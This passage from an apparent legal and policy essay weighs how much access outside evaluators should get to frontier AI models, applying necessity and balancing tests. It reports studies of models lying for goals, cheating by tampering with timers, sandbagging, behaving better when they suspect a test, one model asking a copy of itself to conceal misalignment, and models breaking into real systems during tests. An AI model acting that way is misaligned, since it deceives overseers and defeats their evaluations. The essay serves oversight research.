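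Evaluators can also learn about hidden abilities and tendencies from a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* compares GPT-5 with such a version, called "helpful-only". In a test that gave the models a goal and an opportunity to lie for it, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3 per cent of runs and the helpful-only version in 93 per cent. With stronger encouragement to pursue the goal, the figures were 21 and 99 per cent. This suggests that safety training greatly reduced the lying. It doesn't show that GPT-5 has a hidden tendency to deceive, since a model trained to be as helpful as possible may have lied because its instructions seemed to call for it.

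### Models that recognise tests

In April 2025, METR reported the limits of its 15-day evaluation of OpenAI's model o3. It had caught o3 cheating in about 1 per cent of attempts, for example by tampering with a timer so that a program seemed implausibly fast. OpenAI's system card for o3 says that METR saw no sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in the model's outputs, but that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily be visible there. Detecting it reliably would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR also warned that testing capabilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

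METR then got some access to chains of thought, which are much less sensitive than activations. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a pilot in which METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about cheating. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3 and gave METR 25 of the chains of thought. METR used these to confirm that the classifier worked, but learned little new about o3 because they closely resembled what o3 had written in its outputs.

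Chains of thought were more useful a few months later with GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped establish that it probably wasn't sandbagging, and uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading also gave METR confidence, and required no access to the model.

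METR also studied test recognition through outputs. It planted fake labels in some of GPT-5's tasks, describing what kind of test each one was. The model refused more often when a label described the task as a test of dangerous hacking abilities, but it rarely mentioned the label in its final output, according to a passage from METR's report that Ivanov quoted. Someone reading the replies one by one would probably have missed the effect, but an evaluator could find it by comparing labelled and unlabelled tasks, without seeing the model's internals.

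Apollo Research's case for deeper access relies on more direct experiments. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited o3's chain of thought. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is good evidence that o3 behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Ordinary query access wouldn't have allowed the experiment, though the researchers edited only text, not activations.

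Chains of thought have limits as well. Apollo Research studied a model late in its training that sometimes reasoned so elaborately about the purpose of its tasks that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a test. A model might also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and Apollo cites Anthropic's work on its model Mythos Preview as evidence that this happens. The model stated that it might be in a test 0.8 per cent of the time. Anthropic found unstated recognition 6.5 per cent of the time using tools that read the model's activations, and signs of it 16 per cent of the time using another tool that translates activations into text.

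If those figures are right, an evaluator who reads only the chain of thought misses most cases. But nobody knows the true rate, so we can't tell from the figures how often the tools are wrong, and the false alarms in the sandbagging game are a reason for caution. Anthropic's steering experiments are more convincing. Suppressing the model's representations of being in a test made some kinds of misbehaviour more common, which suggests that these representations affect what the model does. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because AuditBench showed that steering can itself produce misleading behaviour.

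Apollo is also an interested party, since it wants this access for its own work. Still, AuditBench is a poor rebuttal to Apollo's argument, because most of the behaviours it tests appear in ordinary conversation if the investigator raises the right subject. Black-box tools would have less to find in a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. I think access to activations passes the suitability step for this aim, but the evidence is modest and comes mainly from a developer's own staff. Charnock and colleagues observed that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, which helps explain why there isn't more evidence.

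More access doesn't fix a test that is badly suited to the model. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to raw chains of thought and a version without safeguards, and still couldn't measure its capabilities reliably. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored cheating: about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR needed tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, or a better way to score cheating, more than it needed to see activations.

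METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because it suggested OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would want to know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't answer this question and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. That could mean access to training records and monitoring as much as to the model's activations.

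### Which access serves which aim

The table below applies this evidence to the main aims of an evaluation. "Strong" means that an experiment found a clear gain in what evaluators could learn, and "weak" means that the gain was small, inconsistent or hard to attribute to the access. "No evidence" means only that none of these experiments tested that kind of access for that aim. For example, reading the training data is an obvious way to check for copyrighted books, even without an experiment to prove it.

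The ratings in the column for a copy of the weights reflect the fact that none of the researchers compared having a copy with using an interface that allowed the same fine-tuning and the same view of activations. Several of them had the weights, but their results support giving evaluators those operations, not a copy of the weights. The ratings will change as tools improve, so a developer that refuses access to activations because current tools are poor should expect the request again.

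| Aim | Chain of thought | Version without safeguards | Fine-tuning | Activations | Copy of the weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure dangerous capabilities | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | No evidence | No evidence |
| Look for hidden objectives | Strong | Weak | No evidence | Weak | No evidence | Weak |
| Check the developer's own commitments | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
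| Check copyright compliance | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

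## The necessity step and whether less access would do as well

A measure fails the necessity step only if an alternative is both less intrusive and equally effective. A developer that objects to handing over its weights would therefore have to propose a kind of access that burdens it less but lets the evaluator learn as much. The experiments with planted flaws don't settle whether an evaluator could learn as much through an interface as from a copy of the weights.

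"Necessary" has a narrower meaning in law than the everyday sense of "indispensable". A court takes the level of effectiveness the authority has chosen as given and looks for a milder way to reach it. Light access and deep access to the same model can therefore both be necessary, each for the level of effectiveness it achieves.

### The frontier of burden and effectiveness

Mougan and colleagues picture the step as a graph with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each method of evaluation is a curve, because evaluators can run the same method with more or fewer samples, or with better or worse supporting software, and each choice gives a different point. Burden includes interference with the developer's business, systems or users, and the cost of designing and running the evaluation. If *E*(*x*) is the effectiveness of an evaluation *x* and *B*(*x*) is its burden, then *x*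 fails the necessity step when there is another evaluation *y* with

*E*(*y*) ≥ *E*(*x*) and *B*(*y*) < *B*(*x*)

The evaluations that survive form a Pareto frontier, a line along which nobody can learn more without imposing more burden.

Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Evaluators could test for this with three existing methods. HonestCyberEval is cheap and self-contained, but it points the model to code in which researchers have planted flaws, a hint that no real attacker gets. A model that fails even with the hint probably poses little risk, but success is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, so a model is less likely to pass everything or fail everything, but evaluators must set up and coordinate several systems to run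 it. CyberGym requires the model to find and exploit flaws from start to finish. Its larger and more varied set of flaws makes its results statistically firmer, but it seems to cost the most.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method can reach some level of effectiveness that the other two can't reach with as little burden. The necessity test therefore rules out none of the three. It could still rule out a particular use of one, for instance if a regulator ran CyberGym on so few flaws that BountyBench would reveal as much with less burden. They base this conclusion on descriptions of the methods rather than measurements, and offer it only as a simplified illustration.

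Real comparisons would probably eliminate even fewer options, because informational value has several dimensions. One evaluation may be more realistic and another more reliable, so neither rules out the other. If five options had random and independent scores, an average of 2.3 would remain after a comparison on burden and one measure of effectiveness, and 3.3 would remain with two measures of effectiveness. In practice, more informative options also tend to be more burdensome, so even more would remain.

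### Five kinds of access compared

The table below applies the same reasoning to access, for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. The scores are invented, with effectiveness out of 100 and burden out of 10.

| Access | Effectiveness | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Query interface | 40 | 1 |
| Interface with safeguards off and reasoning visible | 60 | 2 |
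| Activations read through a developer-hosted interface | 75 | 4 |
| Weights inspected on the developer's premises | 85 | 5 |
| Weights copied to the evaluator | 85 | 9 |

The query interface passes the necessity step because no option is less burdensome. Turning the safeguards off and showing the reasoning passes because only queries are less burdensome, and they score 20 points lower. Access to activations and on-site inspection of the weights both pass because, in each case, the less burdensome options reveal less. Only giving evaluators a copy of the weights fails, because inspection also scores 85 points and has a burden of 5 instead of 9. The copy's burden is higher largely because it creates a second place from which the weights could be stolen.

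The necessity step therefore reduces the developer's burden by 4 points with no loss to the evaluator. But it provides no basis for choosing among the four remaining options, which range from 40 to 85 in effectiveness and from 1 to 5 in burden. Apollo's request for activations and the developers' offer of queries both pass this step and go on to balancing.

The bottom two options in the table differ in mode but not in depth. The necessity test is most useful for comparisons like this, because a change of mode can reduce the burden and leave the evaluator with the same information. Reducing depth nearly always deprives the evaluator of something, so the shallower option is rarely an equally effective alternative.

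The result is also fragile. If the copy scored 86, it would pass too, and the necessity step would eliminate nothing. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether evaluators can do without a copy.

### Ways to study a model without taking a copy

An evaluator might use an interface hosted on the developer's servers to request the activations in one layer while the model processes 500 prompts. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) cites projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric as evidence that the tools for this exist.

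Nobody can copy the weights directly through such an interface, but its outputs can reveal details of the model. A language model computes its logits by multiplying a list of *d* activations by a matrix of weights. This means at most *d* sets of logits can be linearly independent, so an outsider who collects enough sets can count the independent ones to find *d*, the width of the model's last layer. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used token probabilities to work out details like this. Bucknall and colleagues think that contracts could control the risk, and that developers might learn to detect the systematic queries that such an attack requires.

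A developer can also cap how much data leaves its servers. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to steal them all. But if the model has 100 layers with 10,000 activations each, and each activation takes two bytes, then every token produces two megabytes of activations. Under the same cap, an evaluator could export raw activations for only 500 tokens a day. It would have to run its probes on the server and export only their scores.

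For evaluators, the main weakness of a hosted interface is that the developer can watch them work. Some developers promise certain customers not to store their queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. One proposed interface would require the developer to read and approve the evaluator's code. Some developers see an advantage in watching. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. This is a good reason to let evaluators share their methods, but it doesn't justify requiring them to.

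An on-site room brings the evaluator to the developer's machines. A model has too many weights to read directly, so inspecting them means running programs on them, including kinds of fine-tuning that a hosted interface may not offer. Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries use, such as escorts, staff screening, accounts that expire automatically and bans on wireless connections for outsiders' devices. These controls make it hard to remove the weights, but evaluators will still remember what they learned, which matters if they later work with a competitor. The developer can still observe the tests, and the evaluator depends on the developer's computers and schedule.

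In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible", because no international body has the authority to inspect AI companies and governments may suspect foreign evaluators of espionage. They thought voluntary visits were already possible, and assessors confirmed this by joining Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026.

Secure enclaves are designed to protect both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs programs in memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and it can produce a signed statement of which program it is running. The developer loads encrypted weights, the evaluator loads encrypted questions, and only the agreed results come out, so the developer would no longer be able to see what the evaluator asks. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration, but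 it could only run a benchmark and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties had to be online at once. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect a model's inputs, but didn't know whether they could handle models with billions of weights. Size is probably less of an obstacle now that Nvidia builds this kind of protection into its data-centre chips. Open-ended research remains difficult because the parties have to agree beforehand on what may leave the enclave.

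A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove a claim about a model without revealing its weights. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if the weights did. It then runs a test and produces a mathematical proof, which anyone can check, that a model with that fingerprint gave those answers. The developer therefore can't swap in another version unnoticed. If evaluators only need to confirm that customers get the version that passed a test, such a proof could make any access to the weights unnecessary.

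Cryptographic proofs are much less useful for exploration, because each one covers a computation fixed in advance. A proof shows that the developer ran the test correctly, but not whether the test was any good. According to Bucknall and colleagues, two designs from 2024 also assume that the developer sees the whole audit. Tlaie and Farrell say that nobody yet knows how well such proofs scale to the largest language models. Homomorphic encryption, which would let evaluators compute on encrypted weights, is even further from practical use. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs. That requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control.

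In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs needed to become more efficient before evaluators could rely on them at scale. They also warned that developers may lack staff with the time or experience to set up safeguards for deeper access. The realistic alternatives to giving evaluators a copy of a frontier model for open-ended work are therefore a hosted interface and an on-site room.

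A court can't treat an alternative as equally effective if it doesn't work yet. This gives developers a reason not to build alternatives, because a developer that never builds an interface for activations can say that no safe way to provide them exists. At the balancing step, Mougan and colleagues would discount burdens that developers bring on themselves. The same reasoning applies equally well to the necessity step.

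Both realistic alternatives let the developer watch the tests, whereas an evaluator with a copy of the model can work in private. Inspection and a copy should therefore get the same score only if the evaluator doesn't need to hide its tests. If it has secret questions that would lose their value once the developer saw them, a copy might score 88 points, in which case the necessity step would no longer rule it out.

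### What counts as equally effective

Germany's Constitutional Court applies the rule strictly. Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist, derived this reading from his view that rights are principles which the state must realise as far as the facts and the law allow. If two measures serve the public equally well and one harms a right less, choosing the harsher one sacrifices part of the right with no added public benefit.

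Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, argues that the strict reading is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because judges can nearly always imagine a milder measure. For example, Alexy thought Germany was obviously justified in making tobacco companies print health warnings on cigarette packets. Bilchitz replies that the state could have made the companies pay for public education instead, which might have worked better without interfering with their packaging. A court applying the strict reading might then have had to strike down a sensible law.

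The reading is too weak when the milder measure works slightly less well. In the *Beit Sourik* case of 2004, villagers challenged the route of Israel's separation barrier, and a group of retired officers proposed another that would have harmed the villagers less. The military commander said the officers' route would provide less security. The Supreme Court accepted this, so the official route passed the necessity step, but the court struck down much of it at the balancing step. Disputes over access are likely to go the same way, because an evaluator that wants a copy of the weights needs to name only one useful thing it couldn't learn on the premises to pass the necessity step.

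Mougan and colleagues soften the strict reading by treating evaluations as equally effective if the difference between them is negligible for the risk in question. They accept that where the evidence is incomplete, deciding what is negligible requires a value judgement. Suppose the evaluator in the five-option example asks for a copy of the model. If a difference of up to 5 points is negligible, the developer can offer inspection on its premises instead. If up to 10 points is negligible, it can offer activations through an interface. If up to 25 points is negligible, it can withhold the activations and offer only the visible reasoning and the version without safeguards.

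This tolerance gives absurd results if a court applies it to each substitution separately. Suppose a loss of up to 20 points is negligible. Activations can then replace inspection at a loss of 10 points, the version without safeguards can replace activations at a loss of 15, and plain queries can replace that version at a loss of 20. The evaluator ends up with queries, which score 45 points less than inspection. To prevent this, a court should compare each alternative with the access originally requested. An alternative to the copy would then need at least 65 points, and the least burdensome one that qualifies is the interface for activations.

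Canada's "minimal impairment" test is looser. In the Supreme Court's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), Chief Justice McLachlin wrote that an alternative doesn't have to serve the government's aim to exactly the same degree, as long as it protects that aim sufficiently. Members of a religious community who believed that the Bible forbids photographs had asked for driving licences without them. Even under this test, they lost by four votes to three. Alberta wanted a photograph of every licence holder in a database to prevent identity theft, and any exemption would have left a gap. Justice Abella pointed out in dissent that more than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and so weren't in the database anyway.

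In the access example, the result under the Canadian reading depends on how much information is sufficient. If 70 points are enough to decide whether to release the model, access to activations through an interface is sufficient, and both inspection and the copy fail. If the decision requires 80 points, inspection passes. The Alberta case shows that an authority can avoid the looser test by wording its aim broadly, as a regulator would by stating its aim as "complete assurance" about a model.

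Canadian courts also give the government some room. McLachlin wrote in *RJR-MacDonald* that a law within a range of reasonable alternatives doesn't fail merely because a judge can think of one that fits slightly better. Since inspection burdens the developer only one point more than the interface, a Canadian court might let a regulator choose inspection even if 70 points were enough. "Minimal impairment" can therefore help the developer, who may offer something slightly less effective, or the regulator, who may demand something slightly more intrusive than it needs.

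The European Court of Human Rights is even more lenient in property cases. In *James v United Kingdom* (1986), the Duke of Westminster's trustees challenged a law that let long-term tenants buy the freeholds of their homes. According to *Human Rights as Balancing Tools* (Christoffersen, 2013), the court refused to apply a strict necessity test and treated the existence of alternatives as just one factor. A developer that relied on its property rights before this court would therefore gain little by showing that interface access would have been enough.

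Bilchitz proposes a middle position with four parts. A court identifies the possible alternatives, keeps those that achieve the aim to a real and substantial degree, estimates how each affects the right, and then compares them overall. The comparison requires some balancing, as Bilchitz thinks any honest version of the necessity step must. He would still keep this comparison separate from the final balancing step.

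If an evaluator requested a copy of the weights, a court following Bilchitz would exclude enclaves until they can support this kind of research. It would probably also exclude queries, because they reveal less than half of what there is to learn, and perhaps the version without safeguards. That would leave inspection and activations as alternatives. The court would probably prefer inspection, which provides 10 more points than activations and adds one point of burden. On the same scores, the strict reading leaves four options open, the Canadian reading can stop at activations, and Bilchitz's ends with inspection.

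His approach is the most useful of these for access disputes, where two options will rarely be exactly equal. Its drawback is that a court comparing options overall must already judge how much burden the extra information justifies. This moves part of the balancing to an earlier step, where the parties may not notice it.

The readings also differ in what they require the developer to prove. Bilchitz describes an Israeli judge, Justice Goldberg, who wanted the challenger to identify a specific, clear alternative that would infringe the right significantly less. Bilchitz objects that such a presumption lets courts avoid examining whether a law is necessary. The objection has less force in a dispute over access, where the developer holds most of the evidence. If the developer had to describe an actual interface and the operations it would support, the developer also could not defeat a request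 by citing a hypothetical alternative.

### Exhaustion rules in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act writes a version of the necessity test into law for some kinds of access to high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for biometric identification or for use in medical devices. Article 74 gives the national authorities that police these systems full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. Where appropriate, they view the data through an interface or other remote access. They can see the source code only after a reasoned request, and only if it is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Tests and audits that use the provider's data and documentation must also "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

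The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the corresponding rule for notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale. They start with the documentation and the data, and can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If they aren't satisfied with the provider's tests, they must carry out their own. Point 4.5 lets them see the trained model and its relevant parameters, which include the weights, only after all other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient". Article 74 has "or" in place of the first "and", so read literally, a national authority could skip a test by proving in advance that it would be inadequate, while a notified body has to try it first. A notified body could argue that a test isn't a "reasonable" means if research has already shown it to be useless.

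These rules resemble the Canadian reading more than the German one. Lighter access blocks a request for the weights if it is sufficient to assess compliance, even if it is less informative than the weights. If 70 points were enough in the five-option example, a notified body would move up through the options and stop at activations. Point 4.5 doesn't specify how the provider must grant access to the weights. The necessity step would favour inspection on the premises over a copy, and notified bodies already have a right to enter the premises where providers design and test their systems.

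Working upwards from the least access also has drawbacks. If the invented burdens simply added up, trying every option from queries to inspection would impose a burden of 12, more than the 9 for handing over a copy at the start. Real burdens overlap because one interface can serve several stages, and much of the burden of a copy is the risk of theft rather than work. But every extra stage takes time, and evaluators who get only a few days with a model could run out of time before reaching the access they need.

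*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept the wording of both rules but changed who can use them and when. The AI Office now has the Article 74 powers over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can seek source code through a simple request, which the provider may refuse, or require it through a binding decision, which the provider can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. It can also order providers to give access to their AI systems and explain them, and this power has no exhaustion condition of its own. If the office needs a national judge's permission to inspect a company's premises, the judge may check whether the coercive measures are excessive but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

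The amendments also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for most uses the Act lists as high-risk and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until these requirements apply, an authority will struggle to show that it needs source code to check compliance with them. Even afterwards, point 4.5 may matter little. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency*, observes that the Act relies mostly on providers to assess their own high-risk systems. Where no notified body is involved, nobody can use point 4.5 to ask for the weights.

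## The balancing step and a worked calculation

In the five-option example, the necessity step ruled out only the copy of the weights. A court or regulator still has to choose among plain queries, the version without safeguards, activations, and on-site inspection.

### Comparing one level with the next

The balancing step should compare the extra information an evaluator gains by moving one access level deeper with the extra burden of that move. Comparing total effectiveness with total burden can mislead. For example, a copy of the weights scores 85 points for effectiveness and 9 for burden, which may look reasonable compared with no evaluation, even though the copy adds nothing to what inspection already provides.

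| Move | Extra effectiveness | Extra burden |
|---|---|---|
| From queries to safeguards off and reasoning visible | 20 | 1 |
| From there to activations through a hosted interface | 15 | 2 |
| From there to inspection on the premises | 10 | 1 |
| From there to a copy of the weights | 0 | 4 |

Suppose a regulator requires at least 8 points of effectiveness for each point of burden. It would accept the first move and reject the second, which adds 15 points of effectiveness when 16 are required. But moving directly from the version without safeguards to inspection adds 25 points for 3 points of burden, above the required 24. The regulator should therefore check longer moves as well, because they can meet the threshold even when a step within them does not.

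Mougan and colleagues set a more lenient threshold. They would reject an evaluation if they found a "manifest imbalance" between its informational value and its burden, and would then look for a less burdensome one, even if it was less effective. They also describe balancing as selecting a point on the Pareto frontier, which is a different task. The regulator must pick one point, but a court reviewing the choice only has to check that the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit. A demand for activations and a demand for inspection could both pass the court's review.

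Mougan and colleagues list several considerations for the weighing, starting with the model's risk profile, meaning the probability and severity of the harm it could cause and the confidence in those estimates. Suppose access to activations raises the chance of catching a dangerous model from 60 to 75 per cent. If one model in five is dangerous, evaluators catch three more dangerous models for every hundred they test. If one in a hundred is dangerous, they catch one more for roughly every 670 they test, although each test is just as burdensome. Where nobody has estimated the risk yet, Mougan and colleagues suggest relying on early signs, such as the training data, the number of likely users and whether the developer will publish the weights.

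Burden also depends on the developer's size. Lending an evaluator two engineers for a month hardly affects a company with thousands of staff, but it takes a fifth of the workforce from a company with ten. Adjusting for size makes sense for money and staff time, but less so for the risk of model theft. A large developer can more easily afford a secure interface, though its model may also be more dangerous if stolen.

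The discount for self-inflicted burdens can apply to deadlines too. If a developer announces a release for next week and then objects that a month of testing would delay it, the developer has created much of that burden itself.

To avoid misjudging the balance, Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap, unintrusive tests, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails, the evaluation can stop there. If the results are inconclusive or the model does well, evaluators move on to more demanding tests until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. In the hacking example, a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if warning signs appeared. Mougan and colleagues connect this approach to the precautionary principle, which allows EU authorities to act before the science is settled. They think this principle considerably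 strengthens the case for testing until evaluators are confident enough.

Starting with queries alone works only if a model that fails the test really lacks the ability. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models failed on purpose, and Che and colleagues recovered knowledge that had seemed to be gone when models were tested with prompts. For dangerous capabilities, the first round should therefore include a short fine-tuning run as well as queries. Training on a single correct answer was enough to undo the sandbagging, so the run need not use much compute. The developer's main objection would probably be about security.

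### What deeper access puts at risk

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues mapped the security risks for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, and the 39 experts they consulted included people from frontier developers as well as evaluators. Their study covers private evaluators of closed models but not government regulators.

Hurel and colleagues describe seven risks. *Model theft* means getting a working copy of the model, either by taking its weights or by training another model on its answers (distillation). *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. *Model manipulation* means changing the model, for example by planting a backdoor, while a *safety bypass* tricks an unchanged model into ignoring its safeguards. *Accidental exposure* happens without an attacker. *Credential compromise* happens when someone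 steals an evaluator's login details, and *access persistence* when an account stays open after the work ends and someone exploits it. The paper treats weaponisation, or using the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of these risks.

Their access-risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A rating is high if the attack would be significantly harder without the access, medium if the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main route, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The ratings for four kinds of access are below, with a dash where they gave none.

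| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
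| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, so the table alone isn't enough to determine the burden. Querying rates high for safety bypass, but if the developer already sells queries to the public, letting an evaluator query the model adds very little risk.

The column for reading internals combines activations with weights. It rates high for theft because someone who can read the weights may be able to steal them. An interface that returns only activations doesn't provide the weights, so the rating probably overstates the theft risk of the access Apollo wants.

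Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, though they call their ratings indicative and expect them to change. Fine-tuning falls into this category, but it is also the kind of access with the strongest evidence that it helps evaluators. Much of the danger Hurel and colleagues describe comes from altering a model that other people go on to use. An evaluator can instead fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers, and the developer can delete that copy afterwards.

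RAND (2024), an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories that range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. Several would apply to an evaluator with a copy of the weights, including attacks on less secure duplicates and on vendors with access to information. RAND urged developers to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people authorised to use them. Giving an evaluator a copy increases both the number of systems and the number of people.

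The best-known precedent is LLaMA, a language model that Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. We can't estimate from one leak how often approved recipients lose a model, and a developer today would impose stricter controls. Still, a developer can close an interface but can't recall weights once strangers have downloaded them.

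Even if the weights never leave the developer, the techniques and know-how behind a model can escape through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which identified 44 ways to lose this knowledge, rated such human routes as highly feasible even for weak attackers. An on-site room may therefore reduce the risk of weight theft but increase the risk of capability reconstruction, since it brings outsiders closer to the people who know how the model works.

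Testing can also harm outsiders. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

### Alexy's weight formula

A regulator now has a list of gains and a list of burdens, but no way to compare them. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, offers one. His basic rule is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He expresses this as a formula, which for a request for model access becomes

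*W* = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

The terms numbered 1 concern the developer's interests and those numbered 2 concern public safety.

- *I*₁ is the intensity with which the access would interfere with the developer's interests.
- *I*₂ is the intensity with which refusing the access would harm public safety.
- *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the abstract weights of the two principles, or how important each is apart from the facts of the case. Alexy gives the right to life more abstract weight than a general freedom to do as one likes.
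- *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side.
- *W* is the concrete weight of the developer's interests in this case. Above 1, they outweigh public safety and the access is disproportionate. Below 1, public safety outweighs them.

Intensity and abstract weight each take the value 1 for light, 2 for moderate or 4 for serious. Reliability is 1 if an assumption is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

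Alexy derived the scheme from cases. Germany's Constitutional Court considered compulsory health warnings a light burden on tobacco companies and the dangers of smoking a serious reason for them. With the other terms equal, that gives 1/4. In another case, the satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer", and a lower court ordered it to pay him damages. The Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression, and the insult at most a moderate interference with the officer's personality rights. That gives 4/2 = 2, and the court rejected the damages for that phrase.

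Doubling at each grade makes extreme mismatches stand out. Alexy also allows a finer scale with nine grades, from 1 to 256. On that scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street scores 256, while subtracting grades numbered 1 to 9 would give a difference of only 8. He thinks doubling fits the way rights become harder to override as an interference becomes more severe.

Reliability is easily confused with probability. If everyone agreed that giving an evaluator a copy carried a 1 per cent risk of theft, that assumption would be certain, so *R*₁ would be 1 and the low probability would have to reduce *I*₁ instead. Critics doubt that such numbers make balancing more rational, and Alexy himself says that they only illustrate judgements.

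### Two requests for access

Consider an evaluator that gets its request for a copy of the weights past the necessity step because it has to keep its test questions secret. The developer would lose control of its most valuable asset, so the interference is serious, and it is plausible that someone would steal the copy. The developer's property and business freedom get a moderate abstract weight, and public safety gets the highest. Suppose the copy might reveal a serious danger that the evaluator would otherwise miss. This assumption gets the lowest reliability, because no experiment has compared a copy with an equivalent interface:

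(4 × 2 × 1/2) / (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 4/4 = 1

The result is a tie.

Now suppose the evaluator asks only to read activations through an interface on the developer's servers. The weights stay where they are, so the interference is light, though it is plausible that the outputs would leak some details of the model. Refusing access would do moderate harm to public safety, because the evaluator could still learn a good deal from queries and chains of thought. Anthropic's steering experiments make the benefit plausible:

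(1 × 2 × 1/2) / (2 × 4 × 1/2) = 1/4 = 0.25

The safety interest is four times as heavy as the developer's, so the calculation justifies the access.

Changing any judgement by one grade doubles or halves the result. A developer would need three such changes in its favour to defeat the request for activations, since two would only produce a tie. If it persuaded a court that its property deserved the same abstract weight as public safety, the result would rise to 0.5 and the evaluator would still win. The same argument would raise the result for the copy from 1 to 2 and make that access disproportionate.

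Better evidence could move the result for the copy in the other direction. Suppose researchers ran the missing experiment and evaluators with a copy found flaws that evaluators with an interface missed. The safety gain would become plausible and its reliability would rise from 1/4 to 1/2:

(4 × 2 × 1/2) / (4 × 4 × 1/2) = 4/8 = 0.5

The calculation would now justify handing over the weights, although the copy would be no safer than before.

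Alexy defines *I*₂ by what would happen if the authority didn't impose the measure. If the evaluator would then get no useful access, refusing a copy could do serious harm. If it would get on-site inspection, the harm is only the loss of what inspection would miss, which is probably moderate at most. Reducing *I*₂ to 2 in the original calculation raises the result from 1 to 2. An evaluator that counts the whole value of testing in favour of a copy therefore makes the same mistake as one that compares totals.

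### What a tie means

Alexy says that when the two sides weigh the same, balancing doesn't determine a result and leaves the decision-maker with discretion. A measure therefore passes the test when there is a tie. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that an interference is disproportionate only if it outweighs the aim.

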